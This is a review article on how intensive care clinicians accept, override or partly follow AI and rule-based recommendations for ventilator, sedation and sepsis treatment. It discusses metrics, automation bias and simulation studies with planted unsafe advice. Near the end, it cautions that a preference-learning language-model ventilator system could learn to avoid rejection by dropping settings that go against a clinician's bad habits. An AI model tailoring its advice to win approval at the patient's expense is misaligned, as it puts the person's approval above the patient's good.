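# How intensive care clinicians respond to AI and rule-based treatment recommendations

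## Ventilator and sedation recommendations, and what counts as an override

A decision support system is software that uses a patient's data to recommend treatment for that patient. In an intensive care unit (ICU), it may recommend lowering the oxygen setting on a ventilator, giving smaller breaths, or changing the dose of a sedative. Researchers had built systems for ventilators using fixed rules by the early 1990s, and newer ones use machine learning. With many of these systems, a doctor, nurse or therapist still decides whether to act on the recommendation. Researchers study how often these clinicians follow the recommendations, why they sometimes do not, and whether their decisions were right. The findings depend on how ventilators and sedation work, and on what each study counts as an override.

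### What the ventilator settings do

A ventilator blows a mixture of air and oxygen into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone, usually through a tube in the windpipe. Two settings, FiO2 and PEEP, mainly determine how much oxygen reaches the blood. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas, from 0.21 (room air) to 1.0. PEEP, or positive end-expiratory pressure, is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath so that the small air sacs do not collapse. How much carbon dioxide the lungs remove depends on how much gas moves in and out each minute, which is the tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) multiplied by the number of breaths per minute. Clinicians set tidal volume in millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, which they calculate from height and sex as a guide to lung size. Patients who start their own breaths often also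 get pressure support, an extra push the ventilator adds to each breath.

*Transparent decision support for mechanical ventilation using visualization of clinical preferences* (Rees, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) describes choosing ventilator settings as a balance between opposing risks. Too little oxygen deprives the tissues, and too much is toxic. Breaths that are too small or too infrequent let carbon dioxide build up, which makes the blood acidic, while breaths that are too large, too forceful or too frequent injure the lung. Too much pressure support lets the breathing muscles waste, and too little puts the patient under strain.

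A clinician cannot avoid all of these risks at once. For example, a patient with a predicted body weight of 70 kg who receives 8 mL/kg, or 560 mL, 15 times a minute moves 8.4 litres a minute. If the clinician cuts the tidal volume to 6 mL/kg, or 420 mL, the patient needs 20 breaths a minute to move the same amount. Even then, less carbon dioxide leaves the body, because part of every breath fills only the dead space, where no gas exchange takes place. If the dead space is 150 mL, the flow reaching the rest of the lung falls from about 6.2 to 5.4 litres a minute. The clinician can then raise the rate further, which may itself add to the lung injury, or accept more carbon dioxide.

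Experts disagree about how much carbon dioxide and acidity to accept in a ventilated patient's blood. *Effects of PERMISSive lung-protective ventilation on outcome* (Caroli, Hoogenboom and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, now recruiting in the Netherlands and Spain, that compares two policies. In one group, clinicians aim for a normal carbon dioxide pressure (35 to 48 mmHg) and a normal blood pH (7.35 to 7.45). In the other, they slow the breathing as far as they can without carbon dioxide pressure rising above 64 mmHg or pH falling below 7.20. A patient at 60 mmHg and pH 7.25 would normally get faster breathing under the first policy and no increase under the second. A computer system built on either policy would give advice that supporters of the other might reasonably decline.

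Tidal volume is the setting with the firmest guidance, above all in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung injury that often requires a ventilator. Lung-protective ventilation uses small breaths and limits pressure. American and European guidelines both recommend 4 to 8 mL/kg, according to the review *The Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* (2026). The same review gives a limit of 30 cmH2O for plateau pressure, which is the pressure in the lungs when flow stops at the end of an inward breath. Many clinicians also watch the driving pressure, which inflates the lung with each breath and equals plateau pressure minus PEEP. Caroli and colleagues require it to stay below 15 cmH2O.

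The guidance rests largely on a 2000 trial by the ARDS Network, a research group, which compared 6 with 12 mL/kg in 861 patients. More patients survived on the smaller breaths. Park (2025), in *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, accepts that 12 mL/kg was harmful but argues that nobody has shown 6 to be better than, say, 8 or 9, because no randomised trial has compared them directly. Park also reports that clinicians keep to 6 mL/kg in only 20 to 39% of cases. Some miscalculate the predicted weight or are wary of high carbon dioxide. Others judge that the standard volume is too small for the patient, and Park warns against reading every such departure as disregard for the protocol. Park's view of the target is a dissenting one, but the warning holds even if 6 mL/kg is right.

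The evidence on oxygen leaves clinicians even more room for discretion. *Conservative oxygen therapy in mechanically ventilated critically ill adult patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) randomised 16,500 patients in 97 British ICUs to receive either the lowest FiO2 that kept their blood oxygen saturation at 90% or whatever FiO2 their clinicians chose. The first group received 29% less supplemental oxygen. After 90 days, 35.4% of the first group and 34.9% of the second had died, a difference well within chance. Declining a recommendation to lower FiO2 slightly is therefore unlikely, on average, to do much harm or good.

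### Sedation depth

Patients on ventilators often receive sedatives to help them tolerate the tube and the treatment. Staff usually measure the effect with the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), which runs from +4 (combative) through 0 (alert and calm) to −5 (cannot be roused). *Remimazolam used for sedation during spinal anesthesia puncture provides faster sedation effect*, a drug trial that used the scale, defines the levels below zero by how the patient responds to voice and touch. At −1, the patient is drowsy but holds eye contact for more than ten seconds when someone speaks. At −2, the eye contact is briefer, and at −3, the patient moves but does not make eye contact. At −4, the patient responds only to physical stimulation.

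A common sedation target is −1 to +1. Too little sedation leaves patients agitated, and they may pull out their tubes and catheters (*Predicting Agitation-Sedation Levels in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, 2025). In *The impact of sedation depth on the occurrence of delirium and prognosis* (2026), a meta-analysis of 11 studies, deeply sedated patients had 1.34 times the odds of delirium and 1.71 times the odds of death, and stayed in the ICU about a day longer. But the sickest patients may well be the ones who get the most sedative, and the meta-analysis does not claim that the sedation caused the deaths. Randomised trials avoid that problem. In the 15 trials that *Effect of level of sedation on outcomes in critically ill adult patients* (2024) pooled for this outcome, 33.9% of patients in the lighter group died, compared with 34.3% in the deeper group. These results rule out a relative reduction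 in deaths of 16% or more from lighter sedation, but not a smaller one.

Guidelines favour light sedation for many patients and address the choice of drug as well as the dose. *A Focused Update to the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Lewis, Balas and Stollings, 2025) suggests dexmedetomidine over propofol where light sedation or reducing delirium is the priority. A system can therefore recommend a dose, a drug or a target depth of sedation, and a clinician may accept one and reject another.

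The main input to sedation advice is a human judgment, a weakness that ventilator advice shares only in part. Fuchita, Pattee and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-rater Agreement of Richmond Agitation Sedation Scale Assessments in Adult Patients*, had a patient's own nurse and two trained investigators enter the room together, watch the same response to voice and touch, and score it separately. All three gave the same score in 28 of 79 assessments (35%). The nurses tended to score patients as more awake than the investigators did, by about 0.6 of a point on average. The scale did well on statistical measures of reliability, but even a small difference can change the recommendation near a threshold. A program may leave the infusion unchanged at a score of −1 but recommend a lower dose for the same patient at −2. A nurse who declines the lower dose may disagree only with the score, not with the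 program.

### Who makes the change

The person who sees a recommendation is not always allowed to act on it. In North America, a respiratory therapist, a specialist in breathing support, usually adjusts the ventilator. In most European ICUs, physicians and nurses share this work. Rose, Blackwood and colleagues (2011), in *Decisional responsibility for mechanical ventilation and weaning*, surveyed 586 ICUs in eight European countries. Nurses and physicians made ongoing changes to the settings together in 88% of the units, but the countries differed widely. Physicians alone made these changes in 15 of 34 Italian units and in none of the British ones.

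How much nurses decide on their own depends on the ventilator setting as much as on the country. Nurses lowered FiO2 without consulting a physician in 68% of the units, but raised PEEP on their own in only 25%. A more recent survey of Austrian children's ICUs, *Roles and responsibilities of nurses in mechanical ventilation* (2026), shows a similar gap, with oxygen at 98.7% and PEEP at 30.3%. The European figures come from nurse managers and probably overstate the nurses' role somewhat. *Clinical practice, decision-making, and use of clinical decision support systems* (Murali, Ni and colleagues, 2024) cites a Norwegian study in which nursing directors rated nurses' influence higher than physicians did. It also cites a survey from Saudi Arabia, where physicians and respiratory therapists share the main decisions and nurses have little part.

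Counts of followed recommendations can be misleading when the person who sees a recommendation isn't allowed to act on it. Suppose a system displays "raise PEEP" to a nurse in a unit where only physicians change PEEP. The nurse agrees, but the physician is busy and makes the change two hours later. A study that counts only changes made within one hour would record the recommendation as not followed.

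### How the software arrives at a recommendation

Rule-based systems apply instructions that experts wrote in advance. For example, a rule might call for reducing tidal volume by 1 mL/kg if plateau pressure is above 30 cmH2O. Anyone can read the rule and see why it applied.

Physiological-model systems use equations that describe the lungs and circulation. The Beacon Caresystem, a commercial product that Rees and colleagues describe, fits these equations to the patient's measurements. It then predicts the effects of other settings and gives each prediction a penalty for each of the opposing risks described above. It searches for the settings with the lowest total penalty and advises a step towards them. Rees and colleagues note that these settings are optimal only according to the system's models, and that the penalties are subjective. A clinician who worries more about acidic blood than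 about lung injury could follow the reasoning and still choose different settings.

One machine-learning ventilator adviser combines a neural network with rules to recommend a level of pressure support. Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which software uses past patients' records to choose the action with the best predicted later outcome. The reasons for its recommendations are harder to inspect because the program has learned associations that its structure may not explain. This makes it harder for a clinician to tell a surprising but good recommendation from a mistake.

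However a system reaches its recommendation, it can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop system, such as Beacon, the software recommends a change and a person makes it. In a closed-loop system, the software makes the change itself unless a person stops it. Murali and colleagues give the example of INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode that adjusts settings without waiting for the clinician. ICUs already use closed-loop systems, and 55% of the units that Rose and colleagues surveyed reported using some automated mode.

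### Counting responses

Suppose an open-loop system recommends lowering FiO2 from 0.6 to 0.5. If the setting is 0.5 an hour later, there is *concordance* between the action and the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation caused the change. *Acceptance* is the share of recommendations that staff follow within a stated time. If a nurse reads the recommendation and decides to stay at 0.6, that is an *override*. If the setting stays at 0.6 and the record does not show whether anyone read the recommendation, it is an *ignored recommendation*. The nurse may have disagreed, or may have been turning another patient. Disagreement can look the same in the record as workflow friction, meaning the time, steps and interruptions involved in acting on or answering a recommendation. A *reversal* occurs when someone undoes a change that the system, or a colleague following its advice, has already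 made.

A closed-loop system makes changes itself, so they stand if the clinician does nothing, whereas open-loop advice goes unfollowed. A low reversal rate may therefore reflect approval or inattention. A clinician who switches the system off appears in the log only once, although doing so also refuses every later adjustment.

Published figures do not always separate refusals from unread messages. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006) cites earlier reports that 54 to 91% of computer suggestions were "over-ridden, or ignored" by clinicians, a range that combines the two.

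The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. A hypothetical log contains 200 recommendations. Staff opened 120 of them, and there is no evidence that anyone saw the other 80. Of the 120, staff explicitly declined 30, carried out 60 within an hour, and carried out 30 between one and four hours later.

| Counted against | Followed within 1 hour | Followed within 4 hours | Explicitly declined |
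|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 issued | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| The 120 opened | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The same clinician behavior can give an acceptance rate anywhere from 30 to 75%, depending on how acceptance is defined. A researcher who counted every recommendation not carried out within an hour as an override would report an override rate of 70%.

No single time window suits every recommendation. Nurses in the units that Fuchita and colleagues studied record a RASS score every two to four hours, so staff may reasonably wait for the next assessment before responding to sedation advice. A ventilator change, by contrast, can take a minute. A longer window includes slow responses, but it also includes matching changes that staff made for other reasons.

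The measured adherence rate also depends on what counts as one recommendation. Beacon limits most pressure changes to 2 cmH2O at a time, so it presents a calculated 5 cmH2O reduction in pressure support as steps of 2, 2 and 1 over about half an hour. A clinician who makes the first two changes and refuses the third has followed two of three recommendations (67%) and made four-fifths of the intended reduction, but has not reached the recommended setting. A system that repeated the refused step every ten minutes would add six refusals an hour from one disagreement. Other systems may count "no change" as a recommendation, which raises the rate because it is easy to follow. Studies also have to define how closely a setting must match the advice. If the advice is 420 mL and the clinician sets 430 mL, most people would call that a match, but 450 mL is less clear.

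Even a well-defined rate does not measure the system's influence. Suppose that 60 of 100 recommendations match what staff did, but 45 would have matched without the system. The system then changed about 15 decisions, or roughly 27% of the 55 in which staff would otherwise have done something else. The 15 is a net figure, so if the advice also deterred some clinicians from a recommended change they had been about to make, it persuaded more than 15 others.

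The 45 is hard to measure. One way is to run the software in a comparison group without showing anyone its recommendations, then count how many decisions match them. Another is to ask clinicians for their plan before showing them the advice. With a separate comparison group of 100 decisions, and assuming each decision is independent, the estimate of 15 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29. A study of that size could show that the system probably had an effect, but could not estimate the size of that effect precisely.

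### When the recommendation is wrong

Whether a high acceptance rate is welcome depends on the quality of the advice. There are four possibilities.

| | Clinician follows | Clinician declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Good recommendation** | The patient gets the benefit | The patient misses the benefit |
| **Bad recommendation** | The error reaches the patient | Appropriate override |

An *appropriate override* is one that reviewers or outcomes show was right for that patient. Sittig and colleagues list some ordinary reasons for appropriately overriding a drug alert: the benefit outweighs the risk, there is no good alternative, or the patient has already tolerated the drug. They add that almost all of the alerts were correct in the studies with very high override rates, so most of those overrides belong in the top right cell.

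The bottom left cell includes *automation bias*, which means following a machine's recommendation when one's own judgment or the data should have led to rejecting it. The cell also includes cases without bias, such as when a clinician follows advice that is wrong because a sensor failed and nobody at the bedside could have known.

The override rate alone cannot distinguish good advice from automation bias. For example, two hypothetical units could each receive 100 recommendations and decline five, an override rate of 5%. In the first unit, only five recommendations are bad, and staff decline all of them. In the second, 20 are bad, and staff decline four of these and one good recommendation but follow the other 16 bad ones.

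Real recommendations are difficult to sort into the four cells because the evidence often does not support a single right answer for settings such as FiO2. Clinicians also disagree with one another. In a simulation study that Murali and colleagues describe, clinicians judged about a third of the advice unacceptable, and they thought poorly of their colleagues' suggestions as well as the computer's. Reviewers who grade overrides will disagree in the same way. They also need to grade the recommendations that staff followed, because a study that reviews only overrides cannot find bad advice that clinicians accepted.

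## Experiments with written cases and simulated patients

In routine care, nobody knows what a clinician would have done without a recommendation, and often nobody knows whether the recommendation was good. In experiments, researchers can address both problems by presenting the same patient to many clinicians, showing advice to only some of them, and deliberately including advice that the researchers believe is dangerous.

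The most informative experiments on ICU staff concern sepsis rather than ventilation. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure often falls. Clinicians treat this with intravenous fluid, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart rhythm. Experts disagree about the right balance between the two, as they do about carbon dioxide in ventilated patients.

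### How far advice moves a decision

Two of the experiments used the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning model that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 86 ICU doctors a series of patients on a computer and asked for both doses for the next hour. Each doctor chose doses for some patients unaided. For others, the doctor saw either a chart of the doses colleagues had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen for that patient with and without advice.

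On average, doctors who saw the AI's doses prescribed fluid at rates that differed from the unaided doctors' by 90 mL an hour, compared with 70 mL an hour for those who saw the chart of colleagues' doses. For both fluid and vasopressors, only the AI's effect was statistically significant. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it does not show how far doctors moved towards the recommended dose. The result is also weak evidence that doctors trust a machine more than their colleagues, because the chart displayed a spread of doses while the AI gave a single number, and the two did not suggest the same amounts.

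Doctors' prescriptions varied less when the AI or the chart suggested lower doses than unaided doctors had given, and varied more when it suggested higher ones. Some doctors may have followed the higher doses while others refused them. Neither a doctor's attitude to AI nor years of experience strongly predicted how closely that doctor followed the model.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, used their own copy of the AI Clinician and asked clinicians to think aloud as they worked. The 24 participants, all from one American academic hospital system, were 15 attending physicians (the most senior doctors in the unit), six advanced practice providers and three fellows (doctors in specialist training). Each worked through four patient cases taken from real hospital records. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the model's recommendation differed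 from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. For example, it might recommend a vasopressor and no fluid where the usual choice was fluid and no vasopressor. The agreement rates therefore describe contested cases rather than routine care.

Participants saw the patients in random order but the displays in a fixed order. They treated the first patient without AI and saw a recommendation in plain text for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw five ranked treatments and how often past clinicians had chosen each. Participants chose whether to increase, decrease or leave unchanged the fluid and the vasopressor, but did not enter doses.

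Participants chose the same action as the AI for both treatments in about 42% of decisions when they could see its recommendation, and in 33% when they could not. This difference comes from only 72 decisions with AI and 24 without, and could easily be due to chance. If each decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 percentage points lower with AI to 30 points higher. Participants also always made the unaided decision first, when the task was new to them, which may also have affected the comparison.

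The cases were also less contested than the researchers had intended. In two of the four, the model's advice was in the same direction as the choice most attending physicians made without it. This helps explain why a third of the unaided decisions matched the advice.

The think-aloud recordings suggest that even 42% overstates the influence of the advice. The researchers judged that it had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI on the screen, so in many of the matches the clinician probably reached the same decision independently. The advice may also have moved some clinicians away from the usual treatment without moving them all the way to the recommended one, which a count of matches would miss. Participants agreed with the majority of attending physicians in 63% of decisions without AI and 50% with it, though these differences too were not statistically significant. Of the 36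 AI-assisted decisions that departed from that majority, only six fully matched the AI.

### Taking part of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they used the advice. Seven ignored it throughout. They usually had a firm plan before they saw the recommendation, and if they discussed it, they mostly criticised it. It still made some of them less sure of themselves. One participant, who gave only fluid, said it had made them think more about starting a vasopressor.

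The largest group, 12 people, negotiated with the advice: they accepted the fluid but declined the vasopressor, or accepted a treatment but changed the dose. Some accepted both treatments but wanted to give the fluid first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if blood pressure had not risen. The group disregarded the advice entirely in half of its 36 decisions, but its members still rated the AI as more useful than the other participants did (4.6 versus 2.8 on a seven-point scale).

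Three participants accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, mostly depending on how unsure they felt. The remaining two trusted the AI enough to follow at least part of every recommendation. Both were attending physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored the advice, so seniority did not obviously separate the groups.

A log that recorded only "followed" or "not followed" would be a good record of the three clinicians who considered the advice but a poor one of the 12 who negotiated. The same problem would arise with a ventilator system that recommended a lower FiO2 and a higher PEEP. If a clinician lowered the FiO2 but left the PEEP alone, a strict count would classify the response as an override, even though the clinician had used part of the advice.

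A much larger experiment tested whether this selective use leads to better decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each. The advice came from a newer model, which finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died. The model had performed well on past records overall but worse in complex cases like these. Five specialists who had not seen the model's output scored every possible treatment in advance, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient.

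The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice and withheld it for one case per physician as an unaided comparison. They also estimated how often the decisions would have been optimal if physicians had always followed the advice.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Estimate if always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
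| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, and better than physicians who saw options to avoid. Their nine-point advantage over unaided decisions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment does not establish that weak advice improved care. It does show that physicians can receive advice worse than their own judgment and still make better decisions than the model recommends.

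When physicians saw a single recommendation on the screen, they chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they could not see it. The increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests some automation bias. The advice also affected how often physicians chose neighbouring treatments, those one step away from the recommended one, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor. When the advice was good, they chose these less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they seemed to choose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%). Under poor advice, a neighbouring treatment was much more likely to be optimal than one further away.

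With only six cases, that last result may partly reflect where the specialists' preferred treatments happened to lie. If a recommendation were wrong by several steps, adjusting it by one step would still leave the patient with the wrong treatment. The physicians' comments offer some support for the idea that the advice made them think. Seven wrote that it had led them to look harder at the case, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Several physicians who saw options to consider were frustrated that the system suggested conflicting treatments with similar confidence.

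The lists of options to avoid did some harm because, when the advice was poor, they could steer physicians away from a good treatment. In such decisions, physicians chose a listed treatment 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the warning.

AI displays can influence treatment even without recommending one. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), 25 fellows thought aloud about four sepsis cases while using several displays. Some displays gave a recommendation, while others gave only a risk estimate or a summary of what past clinicians had done. For one patient with excess fluid in the body, 19 fellows saw a display that mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove fluid. Twelve of them considered giving a diuretic, and nine of those twelve chose to give one. Of the six fellows who had no AI, one considered a diuretic. The numbers are small,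 but they suggest that showing doctors an option may matter as much as ranking it first.

### Where the model did not fit clinical practice

Some refusals in the 2023 study had more to do with how the AI Clinician divides up patients, doses and time than with trust. Every four hours, the model assigns each patient to one of 750 states based on vital signs, blood tests and other measurements. It then picks the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses with the best predicted outcome for that state, from 25 combinations made up of five levels of each. All patients in the same state get the same recommendation, and the model keeps no separate record of how each patient reached that state.

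Clinicians found the fluid levels strangely low. The model's designers had set them by dividing past doses into groups of roughly equal size, and patients had received little fluid in most four-hour periods. The third of the five levels was 75 mL over four hours. Guidelines for sepsis with low blood pressure suggest about 30 mL per kilogram of body weight at the start, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, 28 times as much. A clinician could therefore agree that the patient needed fluid but still find the recommendation useless. One participant compared the recommended dose to "sprinkling water on her".

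The four-hour steps suited stable patients, but several clinicians were unwilling to commit to riskier treatment for that long. They preferred to give some fluid, reassess after an hour or two, and then decide about a vasopressor. In a simple count of how often clinicians followed the recommendations, this delay would look like a refusal. Clinicians would have the same objection to ventilator software that updated its advice only every four hours.

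Clinicians also wanted information that the model did not have. Eleven of the 24 said they would examine the patient further, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether circulation improved, or by using ultrasound. Sivaraman and colleagues quote one who proposed settling a disagreement with the AI this way. Others wanted to know how ill the patient looked. Eight participants expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which call for fluid before vasopressors, and tended to think it was wrong when it recommended a vasopressor first. Some evidence favours early vasopressors, so the model might have found a better treatment for those patients, but it gave the clinicians no way to tell whether it had.

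### Spotting unsafe advice

The two models above gave advice of uncertain quality. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) wrote the advice themselves so that they could decide which recommendations were dangerous. They tested 38 ICU physicians in a London simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they involved an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was sharply increasing the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

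The physicians believed that the advice came from a real AI system that had done well on past records but had not yet been tested on current patients. They chose doses, saw the recommendation, and chose again. The researchers then asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically, as in a closed-loop system. Choosing to stop it implies a stronger objection than disagreement alone, because a physician might prefer another dose and still see no need to intervene.

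Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, letting through about one in six, and stopped 29% of the safe ones. The researchers made the unsafe doses extreme so that most specialists would find them inappropriate, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the 83%. A ventilator rate set slightly too high, or a sedative dose that is wrong only because of the patient's kidney failure, would probably be harder to spot.

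The abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, for the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice. This includes physicians who did not stop the treatment but asked for a senior opinion. Asking was reasonable, and a senior colleague would probably have stopped the treatment, but nobody in the simulation played that colleague. The published rates are also slightly inconsistent. Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, and senior physicians stopped 83%. The two groups were of similar size, so the overall figure should be about 81%, not 83%. This discrepancy does not affect the main result, and the difference between juniors and seniors was not statistically significant.

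Juniors and seniors differed more clearly in how often they asked for help. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials and seniors in 28%. Physicians wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice and was 36% after safe advice. A senior doctor, if available, may therefore still catch an unsafe recommendation that a junior does not reject outright.

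Colleagues can also persuade physicians to follow unsafe advice. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, after the physician had decided whether to stop the treatment, the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, had decided to stop the treatment but then agreed to let it go ahead. Two people are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where nurses would have no script and would often be the ones to notice that the advice was wrong. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* that expertise alone does not sufficiently protect against harmful advice.

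### The same behavior when unsafe advice is rare

A third of the recommendations in the London simulation were unsafe, and a system with that rate would not stay in use for long. If a system instead made 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them unsafe, and clinicians stopped each kind at the same rate as in the simulation, the expected numbers would be as follows.

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
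| Unsafe | 41.5 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Safe | 275.5 | 674.5 | 950 |
| All | 317 | 683 | 1,000 |

About 276 of the 317 stops, or 87%, would be of safe recommendations, and eight or nine unsafe ones would reach patients. In the simulation, well over half of all stops were of unsafe advice. The difference arises because the clinicians in the example see many more safe recommendations and stop 29% of them, not because they are worse at judging the advice. If only 1% of recommendations were unsafe, fewer than two unsafe ones would reach patients, but 287 of about 295 stops would be of safe ones.

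The example assumes that somebody looks at every recommendation, which may not happen in a busy unit. It also assumes that real errors are as obvious as the planted ones, but clinicians would miss subtler ones more often. Finally, it assumes that clinicians would stay as suspicious as they were in a simulation where a third of the recommendations were dangerous. If they became more trusting, they would stop fewer safe recommendations and probably fewer unsafe ones too.

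Stopping a safe recommendation is not always a mistake either. "Safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, and the physicians' own initial doses for the same patient varied widely. Some of the 276 stops would replace one acceptable dose with another, with little effect beyond taking up staff time, while others would deny the patient a better treatment. The number in each group is unknown because the simulation did not measure which safe dose was best.

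### Explanations

The experiments so far give little support to the idea that explaining a recommendation helps clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice, though developers often propose explanations as a remedy for both problems.

In the 2023 think-aloud study, participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed the chart of influential measurements than when it showed only plain text. They also said the chart version increased their confidence more, but they did not agree with its recommendations more often. Because participants always saw the chart after the plain text, their ratings may have improved partly because they were more familiar with the AI. Patients also seemed harder to treat to participants when the display included the ranked alternatives than when there was no AI, perhaps because clinicians had more information to reconcile.

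Nagendran and colleagues found the same gap between opinion and behavior with a sounder comparison. Doctors' fluid doses differed from those of unaided colleagues by 85 mL an hour when the AI's dose came with an explanation, and by 90 mL an hour when it came alone. Doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that judged the explanations by a satisfaction survey could easily be misled about their effect on doctors' decisions.

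In both studies, the software explained its recommendation by listing measurements that had placed the patient in one of the 750 states. From this, a doctor could see how the model had classified the patient, but not why more fluid should help. One participant in the think-aloud study could not see why low blood urea should lead to fluid rather than a vasopressor, and went against the AI. Some doctors in the other experiment also found the listed measurements medically implausible. The experiments show that a list of influential measurements adds little, but another kind of explanation might still help.

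The screen in the London simulation showed four kinds of explanation at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the predicted risk of death, which measurements had mattered most, and which past patients had influenced the model. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked, but they worked properly for only 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these physicians' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. Physicians did not look significantly more at the explanations, and Festor and colleagues found no sign that they went back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to work out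 what was wrong.

This result is tentative, because the average count for an explanation did rise, from 75 to 94, and the researchers calculated that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. Physicians had also examined each patient before the advice appeared. Someone who already knows that a patient's blood pressure is high does not need to look at the monitor again to reject a large dose of vasopressor. The data suggest that physicians mostly recognised bad advice by comparing it with a plan they had already made. An explanation may be more useful to a clinician who has no plan yet, but the simulation did not test that, because everyone had to choose a dose first.

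### Experiments with ventilator advice

Comparable experiments on ventilation are scarce. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* covers six evaluations conducted between 2012 and 2024, five of which tested tools for patients on invasive ventilation. The evaluations mostly measured outcomes such as time on the ventilator or length of stay, rather than how clinicians weighed the advice.

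*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study. It describes a system that uses several language-model components to interpret a patient's data and propose new ventilator settings. Fixed rules check each proposal for safety, and the clinician then accepts the proposal or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the system revises the part that caused the objection and makes a new proposal. It also learns each clinician's preferences, such as small changes in settings over large ones, or comfort over faster weaning from the ventilator.

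In one study, researchers replayed past ICU records and had clinicians review 100 adjustments. On a five-point scale, the clinicians rated proposals from a system that used a language model at 4.1 for acceptability and 4.5 for safety. Proposals from the same language model working alone scored 2.8 and 2.4. For one clinician, the number of rejected proposals before each acceptance tended to fall as the system learned.

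That fall may mean that the proposals became better for the patient, or only that they came closer to that clinician's preferences. A preference for small steps is fairly harmless, but a clinician may also have bad habits, and a system that learns to avoid rejection could stop proposing settings that go against them. The fixed safety rules reduce this risk but don't remove it, because many poor settings are not unsafe enough to break a rule. Li and colleagues did not include clinicians who chose settings without advice, and they did not deliberately add errors to the advice, so their study provides little evidence of how far ventilator advice changes decisions or how often clinicians would catch a bad setting. Speed would also matter at the bedside. When the researchers ran smaller models on a local computer, the system took about five minutes per adjustment, far longer than changing a setting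 by hand.

The sepsis findings may not fully apply to ventilators. Bad advice should be easier to catch there, because a clinician who lowers FiO2 too far can often see oxygen saturation drop within minutes and put the setting back, and because guidance on tidal volume is firmer than guidance on fluid in sepsis. But nearly all the participants in the sepsis experiments were physicians, and none of the studies tested the bedside nurses and respiratory therapists who make many ventilator changes.

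### What a simulation leaves out

Physicians in the London simulation worked without time pressure. Those whose gaze was recorded spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, and they had no other patients to see and no interruptions apart from the scripted nurse. A doctor responsible for a dozen patients might accept a plausible recommendation to save time, which would raise the acceptance rate, or might not read it at all, which would lower it. The experiments cannot show which is more common.

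Mannequins and written cases also lack some of the evidence that clinicians use to reject advice. Clinicians cannot test how a patient's circulation responds to raised legs, watch the patient breathe for ten minutes, or ask the nurse what happened overnight. In the written cases, they had roughly the same information as the model, whereas much of their advantage normally comes from information the model lacks. These experiments may therefore make clinicians look worse at catching errors than they would be on a ward.

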